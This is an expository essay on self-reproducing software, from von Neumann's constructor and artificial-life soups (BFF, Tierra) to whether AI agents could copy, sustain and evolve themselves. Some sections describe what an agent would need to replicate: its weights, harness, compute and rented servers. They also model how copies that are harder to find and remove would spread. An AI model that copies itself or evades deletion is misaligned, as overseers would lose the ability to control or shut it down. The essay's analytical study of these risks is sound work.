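# Could Self-Organising, Self-Reproducing Artificial Agents Emerge from Digital Systems?

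## What the question asks, and what reproduction in software requires

Self-replicating software produces working copies of itself. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that could build another like itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first computer experiments in which patterns of numbers multiplied and evolved in 1953, while visiting von Neumann's group at Princeton. Self-copying programs later spread outside the laboratory as computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine over a network.

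Agents built on large language models are a new candidate for self-reproduction in software. A large language model is an AI system that has learned from text to write text, including computer code. It becomes an agent when joined to software that lets it take actions on a computer in pursuit of a task. Such an agent can in principle copy files, rent a server and start a program on it, which are most of the steps in making another agent. Could agents like that come to copy, sustain and organise themselves with nobody directing them?

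### Four questions in one

That sentence holds four questions, and an answer to one of them settles little about the rest.

1. Can a replicator arise unplanned? A replicator is anything that leaves copies, whoever does the copying, and whose own features affect how many it leaves. Its origin is spontaneous if it appears where nobody wrote one or asked for one.
2. Can it reproduce without help? Autonomous reproduction means that the system finds the resources for each copy as well as making the copy, and that no human carries out or approves the steps.
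3. Can it evolve? For that, copies must differ from one another and pass their differences on to copies of their own.
4. Can a group of agents organise itself? Self-organisation is order that arises from interactions among the members of a group, with no central plan or instruction behind it.

Each of these can be true without the others. A random search through short programs sometimes finds one that copies itself, according to a survey of earlier experiments in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025). Nobody wrote that program, but it exists only inside a simulator that an experimenter started and can switch off, and it will never evolve if its copies are always exact.

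In 1984 Chris Langton, the founder of artificial life as a research field, published a pattern with the opposite properties. It reproduces without help, but Langton designed it, and it cannot evolve. The pattern is a loop of 86 cells in a cellular automaton, a simulated grid in which each cell repeatedly updates its state according to the states of its neighbours. Where there is free space beside it, the loop builds a second loop. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, class it as a replicator without the heritable variation that evolution needs.

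Engineers routinely use evolution without self-copying. In a genetic algorithm, a program keeps a population of bit strings, each encoding a possible design for, say, an antenna. The program scores the designs, copies the better ones with small random changes and discards the rest. The strings evolve, sometimes into designs that surprise the engineer, but the program does all the copying. Self-organisation doesn't require self-copying either. Starlings can fly as a coordinated flock without a leader and without reproducing. Software agents that divided up tasks by leaving one another messages would also be organising themselves without reproducing.

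### A machine that builds from a description

Reproduction without help seems paradoxical for a machine. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and von Neumann observed that anyone who thinks about factories will conclude that things can only make things simpler than themselves, while anyone who thinks about animals will conclude the opposite. He wanted to design a machine that could make something at least as complex as itself, and to specify the design completely enough to reason about it.

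His machine floats in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts: girders, muscles, switches, devices that weld and cut. It has three units. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the parts around it. The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X, in the form of a long chain that works like punched tape. One round then goes like this:

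1. C starts B, which makes two copies of φ(X).
2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one copy of φ(X) in doing so.
3. C ties the other copy to the new X and cuts the pair loose.

So, given φ(X), the machine A + B + C produces X + φ(X). If X is A + B + C itself, then (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). The argument is not circular, because A, B and C are defined to work for any X before a particular X is chosen. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures for publication, added that if B makes a third copy of the description, the parent keeps one and can reproduce again.

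The design works because A follows the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. Without B, the constructor would have to build every piece of the offspring from instructions, including the offspring's own instruction tape. The description would then have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. Copying the tape without interpreting it avoids this regress. *From Idea to Reality* compares the design to an enormous Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own manual, which is also made of Lego. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, though biologists worked out its structure only in 1953, several years after the lectures.

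A machine could also reproduce without a description, by inspecting itself part by part and building the copy as it goes. Von Neumann considered this and thought it harder than copying a description from a tape, because a machine's parts connect in all directions while a tape runs in a line. Sayama and Nehaniv consider self-inspection an equally legitimate mechanism. The difficulty hardly exists for software, because a program on a disk is already a line of symbols. It can read its own file and write a copy elsewhere.

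Von Neumann's design does not account for fuel, and the machine cannot repair itself. He also took the parts as given, and admitted that in doing so "one has thrown half of the problem out the window."

### How much the surroundings may do

The parts deserve more attention than he gave them in that remark, because anything can be copied if the environment is favourable enough. Red dye spreads through a glass of water until all the water is red, but Cotler and colleagues point out that nobody would call the dye a self-replicating organism.

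The problem can be stated exactly in a cellular automaton, because the rule for updating cells is its entire physics. The computer scientist Edward Moore proposed in 1962 that a pattern replicates itself if, for any number, the grid eventually holds that many copies. This definition is too broad. If the rule is that any black cell blackens its neighbours, a single black cell qualifies. Sayama and Nehaniv describe a family of rules under which each cell's new state is the remainder when the sum of its neighbours' states is divided by a prime number. These rules duplicate every pattern on the grid, and the pattern contributes only its shape to the process.

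Cotler and colleagues set a somewhat stricter condition. The pattern must pass through at least two distinct shapes, and the number of regions in the grid where the same sequence plays out must keep increasing. Langton's loop meets this condition, but the lone black cell does not because it never changes. They propose this as a minimum requirement for any real self-replicator and regard a full definition as an open problem.

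Cotler and colleagues prove that self-replicators can be impossible, even under this weak condition, in a world that can run a general-purpose computer. They construct an automaton in which small moving heads carry out computations, and a single head can compute anything that a computer can. But a head halts permanently when it comes close to another head or crosses cells that another head has marked. Since no information passes between heads, no head can create another, and nothing in this world meets the condition.

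Programmers have long known of quines, programs that print their own source code, and they can be written in every general-purpose programming language. A quine shows that a program can contain enough information to specify itself. But its output is only text, and a second copy of the program runs only if something executes that text.

Cotler and colleagues extend the point to the self-copying programs that researchers have studied since the 1990s. The host system decodes the instructions, allocates memory and schedules the programs, so the program's description is copied but the host does the construction. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) makes a similar distinction. It classes computer viruses as trivial replicators, alongside crystals and biological viruses, because all of them depend on the physics of their current environment. Von Neumann had foreseen that choosing parts that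 are too large and too capable would define the problem away.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proves, in an abstract model, that no measurement on an undisturbed run can distinguish a machine that grows from its description from one that something else duplicates whole. Doubrovinski therefore proposes three tests that interfere with the run. If the machine does grow from its description, the offspring should inherit a change to the description but not a change to the machine, since the description rebuilds the original machine. Removing the machine should also stop the description from being copied. Doubrovinski has not fully proved that von Neumann's own construction passes these tests, but lists the assumptions under which it would. The last test can be applied to AI without any mathematics, by deleting a running agent and leaving its files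 in place. If a company's backup system goes on duplicating the files every night, then the backup system was the copier.

In this literature, "trivial" describes a replicator's logical organisation, not how harmful it is. Influenza is a trivial replicator by the standard of *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*, yet it spreads and evolves very well while relying on the cells it infects for nearly all its machinery. No organism supplies everything it needs. It therefore seems better to treat self-reproduction as a matter of degree, and to ask of each piece of software which parts of the process depend on its surroundings and whether anybody can withdraw that support.

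### What evolution needs

Evolution requires less than self-reproduction does. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together produce natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents in the ways the parents differ (inheritance), and individuals that differ must leave different numbers of offspring (differences in reproduction). The individuals need not be alive or copy themselves, which is why a genetic algorithm satisfies the conditions. Sayama and Nehaniv's own list has two more conditions, finite lifetimes and finite space and resources, which ensure that new generations replace old ones and that individuals compete.

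Barricelli's earliest experiments, which he worked out by hand on graph paper, show that a very simple system can undergo selection without producing anything complex. He used a row of squares, each either empty or holding a positive or negative whole number. At every step, a number n put a copy of itself n squares away, to one side if n was positive and to the other if it was negative. When two numbers landed in the same square, a different number appeared there as a mutation. The numbers varied, were copied faithfully and multiplied at different rates, and the population adapted until it reached a stable state. *From Idea to Reality* quotes Barricelli as complaining that, however many mutations occurred, the numbers would never become anything more complex than plain numbers. He then changed the rule so that a number could reproduce only with a "helper" number at a particular spot nearby.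 Clusters of numbers formed that reproduced as wholes, and some became parasites on others. Lewontin's conditions are enough to start selection, but whether it produces anything elaborate depends on what the replicators can do to one another and to their environment.

The description also carries heritable changes. Von Neumann imagined adding a fourth unit, D, to his machine to do some job unconnected with reproduction. A random change in the body of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the part of the description that specifies A, B or C yields offspring that are probably sterile. But a change in the part that specifies D yields offspring that have an altered D, can still reproduce, and pass the change on. He made the capacity for such heritable mutations part of his definition of self-reproduction, partly to exclude crystals.

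His design has this capacity but, as Sayama and Nehaniv note, no source of random changes, so left alone it would produce identical machines forever. Present-day software is similar. Computers copy files almost without error, so an agent that duplicates its own files normally produces an identical copy. Differences have to come from elsewhere, such as further training, edited instructions, or notes that one copy has accumulated and another has not. Some researchers argue that AI systems as people now build and use them already meet Lewontin's conditions, and others dispute this.

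### What a copy of an AI agent must include

An agent needs four things to run: weights, a harness, a computer and power. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and they must be present wherever the model runs. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. The harness is the program around the model. A model by itself only turns text into more text, so the harness feeds it information and carries out the commands it writes. Harnesses are small, often no bigger than an ordinary application, and the agent's standing instructions and stored notes usually sit beside them. For a model of that size, the computer must have specialised chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Besides power, the computer needs a network connection and, if it is rented, someone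 to pay for it.

A copy that lacks any of the four does not work. Like a quine's printout, weights on a disk do nothing until something runs them. This is why the definition of self-replication includes the word "working". When a headline reports that an AI has copied itself, the copy may not meet that definition.

How much of itself an agent can copy also depends on who holds the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent built on one can in principle copy all its files to a new machine. The companies behind most of the leading models keep the weights on their own servers, and an agent built on such a model exchanges text with those servers over the internet. It can readily copy only its harness, its notes and the password to its account with the company. The copies can run on many machines, but they all stop working if the company closes that account.

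In von Neumann's scheme, the weights and the harness together serve as the description. A computer follows them as instructions when it runs them, and an ordinary copy command duplicates them without interpreting them. Most of the constructor is already at the destination, in the form of chips, an operating system and standard libraries, and no agent manufactures chips. By the standard that Cotler and colleagues apply to programs, then, even a very capable agent would be copying a description and leaving the host to do the construction. The agent's share of the work can still range from nothing, when a person drags its files into a folder, to a good part of the constructor's job, when the agent finds a machine, gets access to it, installs the missing software and works out why the first attempt failed.

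### Copying against removal

In a simple population model, whether an agent that can do all of that lasts depends on two rates. The copying rate, b, is the number of new copies that one copy makes per day. The removal rate, d, is the chance per day that someone or something deletes a given copy or switches it off. The expected number of copies is proportional to e^((b − d)t), where t is the time in days, so it grows if b exceeds d and shrinks if d exceeds b.

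That is an average, and a line that starts from a single copy can have bad luck early. Let q be the probability that the whole line eventually dies out. The first thing that happens to the founding copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or a successful copying, with probability b/(b + d). In the latter case there are two copies, and the line dies out only if the descendants of both do, which has probability q². So

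q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is greater than d, the probability of extinction is the smaller solution, d/b, so the line descended from a single copy survives indefinitely with probability 1 − d/b. When b is less than or equal to d, extinction is certain.

Take b = 0.5 and d = 0.4. A copy then survives for two and a half days on average and makes 1.25 copies in that time. The chance of a lasting line is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20%. The net growth rate is 0.1 a day, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.1, about 7 days. With the copying rate fixed at 0.5, the outcome depends on removal as follows:

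| Removal rate per day | Chance that one copy founds a lasting line | Expected numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | double in 1.7 days |
| 0.3 | 40% | double in 3.5 days |
| 0.4 | 20% | double in 7 days |
| 0.5 | 0% | stay level |
| 0.6 | 0% | halve in 7 days |

At a removal rate of 0.4, the expected number of copies after 30 days is about 20, but results vary widely. About 79 lines in 100 will have died out by then, and the other 21 will average nearly 100 copies each. With ten independent founders at the same rates, the probability that at least one line lasts rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

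The formula assumes that the rates stay constant, that there is always another machine to move to, and that each copy survives or is removed independently of the others. Real networks violate all three assumptions. Copying slows as suitable machines run out. Removal tends to come in batches, because one security update or one closed account can eliminate every copy that depended on the same weakness, so a line that looks safe by the formula may die out within hours. An agent that learned from its losses would lower d over time, which would improve its line's chances of survival.

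Selection also acts on these two rates. In a population with b = 0.5 and d = 0.4, suppose one copy in a thousand has a heritable trait that makes it harder to find, which lowers its removal rate to 0.3. The ordinary copies grow at 0.1 a day and the variant at 0.2. If the variant doesn't die out early, it will on average be as common as the original after about 69 days, even though nobody chose the trait and no copy had it as a goal.

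## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

A self-copying program must exist before copying can outpace removal or variants can compete. In most digital evolution experiments, a person writes the first such program, because a random string of instructions almost always does nothing useful. Since about 1990, a few researchers have instead filled a simulated memory with random instructions, run them, and watched whether a self-copying program appeared.

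### A soup of random programs

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in BFF, a language the team adapted from the tiny programming language Brainfuck. The other 246 do nothing when the computer reaches them, though they can serve as data.

The instructions act through two heads, markers that each point to one byte. Four instructions move a head one place left or right. Two increase or decrease the byte under the first head by one. Two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's. The last two are an opening and a closing bracket, and the code between them repeats until the first head points to a zero. The team replaced Brainfuck's input and output commands with the copying instructions, so a BFF program can act only on itself and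 whatever lies next to it.

One round goes like this:

1. The simulator pairs the programs at random.
2. It joins each pair end to end, making one string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs that string from the first byte, until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters. Code and data share the string, so the running code can overwrite any part of either program.
4. It cuts the string in the middle and returns the two halves to the soup.

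In most runs the simulator also changed random bytes, at a rate of 0.024%. Nothing in the procedure rewards programs, and the simulator itself never copies or deletes them. A program multiplies only if running its code happens to copy the program over its partner.

The design adapts the "Turing gas" that Walter Fontana described in 1990. Fontana's programs were functions in the lambda calculus, a formal notation for computation. When function f met function g, the result of applying f to g joined the population, and the simulator removed one function to keep the total constant. The identity function, a trivial replicator, often took over. It returns whatever it receives, so two identity functions that meet produce a third. In some experiments Fontana banned it. Fontana and Buss (1994), in *What would be conserved if "the tape were played twice"?*, report that when they inhibited self-copying,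 organisations arose that maintained themselves collectively.

### How one replicator works

A replicator that arose in a BFF run begins with the eight instructions `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same eight in reverse order. The bytes between them do nothing. The five instructions `[{.>]` do the copying.

When the joined string starts running, both heads are on its first byte. The instruction `{` moves the second head one place left, which on the first pass wraps it around to the partner's last byte. Then `.` copies the byte under the first head to the second head's position, `>` moves the first head one place right, and `]` sends execution back to the start of the loop. The program's first byte is copied to place 128, its second to place 127, and so on. After 64 passes, a backward copy of the program has replaced the partner. Since the program is a palindrome, this copy is identical to the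 original.

This works only if the replicator comes first in the pair. If it comes second, the other program's code runs first and may wreck it.

### Detecting a takeover

The team looked for replicators by measuring the whole soup, since nobody can read 131,072 programs after every round. A search for identical strings would miss some replicators, because a replicator may not copy all of its idle bytes. The team's measure, which they named high-order entropy, is the difference between how varied the bytes are when counted one at a time and how small a standard file compressor can make the soup. Random bytes are as varied as bytes can be, and a compressor can't shrink them, so the difference is about zero. A soup full of copies of one program still contains many different bytes but compresses to a tiny fraction of its size, so high-order entropy jumps when a replicator takes over.

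As a check, the team gave every byte a unique tag that stayed with it whenever a program copied it. A soup starts with about 8 million tags. The number usually drifts down to about 3 million because programs accidentally copy stray bytes over one another. During a takeover, it drops suddenly, until a few tags account for most of the soup. In one run, the team traced the tags back to the tape where the first replicator had appeared, at about round 2,355. Zeros then spread through the soup before a new family of replicators took over.

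In another version of the experiment, the team laid the programs out on a grid and let each interact only with near neighbours. Replicators still arose and spread outwards in a wave.

### What the 2024 runs found

The team ran 1,000 soups under each of four conditions.

| Start | Rounds | Soups with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
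| Random, with mutation | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Random, plus one planted replicator | 128 | 22% |

The two short conditions test whether the replicators were there by luck from the beginning. About one in five planted replicators took over within 128 rounds. So if 3 random soups in 1,000 showed a takeover in that time, perhaps 14 in 1,000 contained a replicator at the start or acquired one very early. That is far below the 40% seen in long runs. Mutation isn't necessary either, since removing it did not lower the rate. The remaining explanation is self-modification, in which programs rewrite themselves and each other. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that this was the main cause of the replicators, ahead of lucky starts and random mutation.

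But the counts for all four conditions include only runs in which a replicator took over the soup. If a replicator appeared in round 50 and a neighbour overwrote it in round 51, the soup's compressed size would hardly change and the run would count as a failure.

### The 2026 re-examination

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, July 2026) separated a replicator's first appearance from its spread. Two of the five researchers, Luca Versari and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had worked on the 2024 experiment. By 2026 they had a test for individual programs. It runs a program beside a partner made of random noise, then runs whatever the partner has become beside fresh noise, and continues for five generations. It does this in nine separate lines and compares the results. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are consistently preserved. The test allows for idle bytes that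 are never copied and for programs that come out reversed every other time.

The team could use this detector to compare ways of generating programs by the average number of programs they had to test before finding a replicator.

| Source of new programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Fresh random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
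| Fresh random strings, in the mix of bytes that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Fresh random strings, half instructions and half idle bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

In this dialect, bytes in the program set the starting positions of the heads. The value 64 helps because two heads 64 places apart point to matching places in the two programs, so a copying loop needs no further alignment.

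Interaction is thus about six times better than sampling with equal odds and clearly worse than sampling from a suitable mix. This comparison may be uneven, because fresh sampling replaces all 64 bytes at once, while an interaction changes only 1% or 2% of them. So the team also tested mutation alone, where each byte changes with a fixed probability at each step. At a probability of 1 in 100, mutation took 440 million programs to find a replicator when all byte values were equally likely, and 990,000 with the best mix. Mutation alone therefore does far worse than interaction or several times better, depending on how likely each byte value is.

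Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way of searching. That seems right, although the comparison slightly favours the random methods. Setting half the bytes to be instructions requires knowing which bytes are instructions, and adding the value 64 requires knowing how long the programs are. The soup is given neither fact, yet it develops a mix of bytes in which replicators are some 17 times more common than in uniform noise. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) reports a similar sequence in Amoeba, an older system that also starts from random instructions. The mix of instructions became uneven, then short blocks of them spread through memory, and finally some blocks combined into replicators.

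The second half of the re-examination studied spread by tracking each "merger", an event in which a program copies a run of bytes that no program had copied together before. Large structures might arise by mergers of mergers, much as complex organisms arose from simpler ones, and an earlier claim was that capping the depth of this family tree keeps replicators from emerging. With tight caps in place, the first replicators still appeared, only somewhat later, but the caps prevented takeover. Replicators appeared even when the simulator cancelled all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. This was much slower, and only 40% of runs had found a replicator after 50 million rounds.

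This weakens the 2024 inference about origins. Self-modification can produce replicators, since nothing else changed the programs in the runs without mutation. But the 2024 figures don't show that self-modification makes a first replicator likely where chance would not, because they combine how often replicators appear with how often they survive and spread. Replicators arise by chance readily enough, given a suitable mix of bytes. They need interaction to spread, because a program can multiply only by overwriting another.

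The figures from the two papers are only roughly comparable. The main dialect in the 2026 paper has a single copying instruction that also moves the reading head, so its shortest copying program takes four bytes, compared with five for the palindrome's loop. Knierim and colleagues say that other dialects gave very similar results.

### Other languages, and one that failed

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment in several other languages. In a version of Forth, a language that keeps its working values in a stack, replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. This happened because the version has a single-byte instruction that copies a byte to the corresponding place in the partner, and when the stack is empty, the instruction copies itself. Replicators that copied whole programs then developed from it. Replicators also arose in machine code for two real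 processors, the Intel 8080 and the Zilog Z80, run in simulation. On the 8080, they consisted of two bytes repeated over and over.

The Z80 replicators changed after they appeared. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes this change in populations of 2¹⁹ random programs of 32 bytes each, with no replicator seeded. The first replicators to spread were chains of paired instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled the whole program. Selection among inherited differences later replaced them with a compact type. It used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies an entire block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes. Random changes were also less likely to break it.

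The same experiment also gave programs the task of calculating a given polynomial. A program that succeeded was certain to interact that round, unless the run also penalised programs for computing time. One that failed interacted with probability 0.3. The simulator still did not copy programs, so a program that could calculate but not replicate left no descendants. Programs that did both evolved, and the task sped up the change to the compact replicator, which left room for arithmetic. When the team removed LDIR and two related instructions, a replicator arose that copied one byte at a time in a loop, but it took over much more slowly.

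The exception was SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. That is enough to compute anything a computer can. The shortest replicator that the 2024 team could write in it takes 60 bytes. They designed a variant, RSUBLEQ4, in which 25 bytes are enough. No replicator arose unaided in soups of either kind, which stayed almost uniformly random through billions of executions. The soups can sustain replicators, though, because when the team planted one, it often took over quickly.

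### The odds of hitting on a replicator

The length of the shortest replicator may explain this. If a replicator in RSUBLEQ4 had to consist of exactly those 25 bytes, a random 25-byte string would match with probability 256⁻²⁵, or roughly 10⁻⁶⁰, because each byte has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The table gives the same calculation for fewer required bytes.

| Bytes that must be exactly right | Chance per random string | Expected search time at a billion strings a second |
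|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 seconds |
| 5 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 38 million years |
| 25 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 5 × 10⁴³ years |

The calculation assumes that all byte values are equally likely, that each byte is independent of the others, and that only one sequence works. The last assumption is the riskiest. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested it in Avida, a system in which small programs compete for processor time and space. Avida programs are sequences of instructions from a set of 26, and people had written a replicator 15 instructions long. If that were the only replicator of its length, the chance of generating it at random would be 26⁻¹⁵, and a thousand processors testing a million sequences a second each would need about 50,000 years to find it. Adami and LaBar tested a billion random sequences of 15 instructions and found 58 replicators,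 a rate about 10¹⁴ times higher than that estimate.

They express the true odds through a replicator's information content. If a fraction P of all sequences replicate, and each position can hold D different symbols, the information content I is defined by

P = D^(−I)

so that I is the number of symbols that in effect have to be right. For the Avida programs of length 15 it comes to 5.1. Applied to the 2026 result for uniform sampling in BFF, one replicator in 29 million strings, the formula gives 3.1 bytes out of 64. Most of the string can be anything at all.

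In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions, nearly 209 billion in all. Of these, 914 replicate, or about one in 230 million. No seven-instruction program does. The 914 replicators fall into two families, and changing a single instruction never turns a member of one into a member of the other. When the team let each replicator evolve separately, only members of one family acquired new abilities, so which replicator comes first can limit later evolution.

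The figure of 10⁻⁶⁰ is therefore best read as the chance of randomly generating one particular program. No one has counted the replicators in RSUBLEQ4, and the chance of generating any replicator may be far higher. With ten billion random strings, a first replicator becomes likely only if replication effectively requires no more than about four specific bytes. The null result is consistent with any requirement well above that. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that length matters a great deal but is not the only factor.

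One way to make a replicator more likely without changing the language is to adjust the mix of symbols. Adami (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations Concerning the Origin of Life*, argued that if random symbols occur in roughly the proportions found in replicators, the chance of a replicator rises by orders of magnitude. Adami and LaBar drew instructions in the proportions found in their 58 replicators and got 14,495 replicators in a billion programs, a 250-fold improvement. In BFF, the tuned mix improved on uniform sampling by a factor of about 300.

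Cooperation can also make self-copying programs more likely to arise from random code. *Amoeba*'s designers chose its 32 instructions so that a random sequence would need nine essential ones to replicate. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports that colonies arose whose members had only seven, because neighbours shared the pointers that keep a program running. If each essential instruction has a one-in-32 chance of appearing where it is needed, requiring two fewer makes such a program about a thousand times more likely to arise by chance.

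### What the surroundings supplied

The length of the shortest replicator depends partly on the instructions its environment provides. All 914 of the Avida replicators contain the same three instructions, which allocate memory for an offspring, copy into it and split it off. Avida's designers provided each one as a single symbol. Adami and LaBar point out that if one letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in", replicators would be very easy to find.

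Barricelli's numbers come close to that extreme, since the rules of his world did all the copying and only the clusters arose unplanned. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) replicated some of these experiments and report in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* that clusters in his computer runs could even repair themselves. In his world of 512 cells, evolution did not continue indefinitely when one set of rules applied everywhere, but it went on longer when different patches had different rules.

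The supply of resources also affects what emerges. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) filled a memory with random instructions from Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another, and made every execution use up a local resource. When the resource was scarce, little more than simple loops emerged, but when it was plentiful, dense clusters formed around an instruction that splits one thread of execution into two. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that in this line of work, known as Coreworld, replicators of only two instructions often took over. Programs written by people, including some built for the game, were too brittle to survive the random noise.

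### From the soup to an ordinary computer

Random code is much less likely to keep running on an ordinary computer than in the soups, and usually crashes within moments. The operating system gives each running program its own region of memory, and the processor halts a program that tries to write outside it. The soups lack this protection. Greenbaum and Pargellis list the absence of write protection among the significant features of Amoeba, and in BFF each program can overwrite its partner completely. The simulators also let programs continue after errors. BFF ignores bytes that aren't instructions, and the 2024 Z80 simulator redirected any attempt to access memory outside the joined pair back into it.

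So a replicator on an ordinary computer would have to call the operating system to create a file, write itself there and start it. Each of those calls has to be nearly exact, so the replicator would need to be longer than the three to five bytes that suffice in the soups, approaching lengths that the table above shows have almost no chance of arising at random. A replicator that did appear inside a single program's memory would have no neighbours to overwrite, and the 2026 experiments suggest that it would exist for a while without spreading.

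An AI model is extremely unlikely to arise from random code. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier fill 140 gigabytes. Many slightly different files would work just as well, but even if only one byte in a million has to be exactly right, the odds against getting those 140,000 bytes by chance are about 10^337,000 to one. Changing the mix of symbols or adding cooperation among neighbours would not improve those odds enough to matter.

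That rules out an AI agent assembling itself from random bytes, but it has little bearing on an agent that people have already built. The weights then exist, the operating system has a copy command, and the missing part may be a line of thirty characters. Random typing would almost never produce that line, but training heavily skews the mix of symbols a language model produces, making working commands common. The probability that the model writes the line depends on its training and instructions, and can't be estimated by counting bytes.

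## Tierra and Avida: programs that evolve once copying exists

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, bypassed the origin of replicators by writing a self-copying program by hand. He put one copy into an otherwise empty simulated memory and let its descendants evolve through copying errors and competition. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) compared his aim to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of animals appeared, rather than to the origin of life.

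### How Tierra works

Ray's system, Tierra, is a virtual machine: a computer that exists only as a program running on a real one. Its memory, the "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions. The hand-written program, which Ray called the ancestor, is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce:

1. It finds its own beginning and end by searching for two marker patterns, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
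2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a virtual processor of its own and starts it running.

The ancestor's first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps in total, roughly 375 programs fill 80% of the soup, and competition for space begins.

Programs need processor time to copy themselves, much as organisms need food. The simulator runs each program in rotation for a short turn, so a program that needs fewer steps per copy leaves more copies. Equal turns favour short programs, but Ray could remove this advantage by making turns proportional to program length.

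A routine named the reaper deletes programs from the top of a queue whenever memory is too full. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up the queue when it makes errors and down when it succeeds at certain difficult instructions. The oldest programs therefore usually die first, and faulty ones die younger. Once memory is full, total births and deaths roughly balance, but a variant still spreads if its programs copy themselves faster than the reaper deletes them.

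The simulator introduces mutations by flipping one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips random bits throughout the soup at a lower rate. Ray designed the machine's language so that programs could survive such changes. It has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses, so a jump goes to the nearest matching pattern.

Only a block's owner can write to it, but any program can read or run its code. This design choice made parasites possible.

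### Parasites, resistance and cheats

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray showed how changing one bit can produce a parasite. Flipping a bit in the marker for the ancestor's copying routine turns it into the marker for the program's end. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and produces an offspring of that length, which has no copying routine.

This offspring can't reproduce alone. But its search for a copying routine continues into neighbouring memory, and if a complete program lies within range (usually 200 to 400 instructions), the offspring runs that program's routine to copy itself. Parasites like this typically appeared within the first few million steps. When they became common, hosts became scarce, and most parasites had no host within range. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper removed them and the hosts recovered.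 The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

Over about a billion steps, Ray recorded this sequence:

| Length | Type | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Copies itself |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resistant host | Copies itself; the 45-instruction parasite dies out beside it |
| 51 | Second parasite | Persists alongside the resistant host |
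| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Social program | Copies itself only when next to a similar program |
| 27 | Cheat | Sits between social programs and captures execution as it passes from one to the next |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine does not return control. It resets the parasite's processor to the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on that processor makes hyper-parasites. This drove the parasites extinct and left a soup of closely related programs, in which social programs spread. These use one another's markers, which allowed them to be 24% shorter than the ancestor.

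Ray checked some of these relationships by placing chosen programs together in a fresh soup. The 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor but soon died out when placed with the resistant host. Ray also tested fifteen 51-instruction parasites against the resistant host, and only one could invade. He describes such invasions as occasional, so a run does not have to pass through every stage.

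Parasites also preserved variety. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's.

Parasitism and cheating emerged in Tierra without being programmed, but both depend on rules that Ray wrote. If programs could not run one another's code, a 45-instruction offspring could not reproduce.

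### Avida: extra processor time for computing

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began a second system, Avida, at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. By default, an Avida program cannot read or run code in another's memory, which rules out Tierra's kind of parasite. Programs can gain extra processor time by performing computations the experimenter has chosen to reward.

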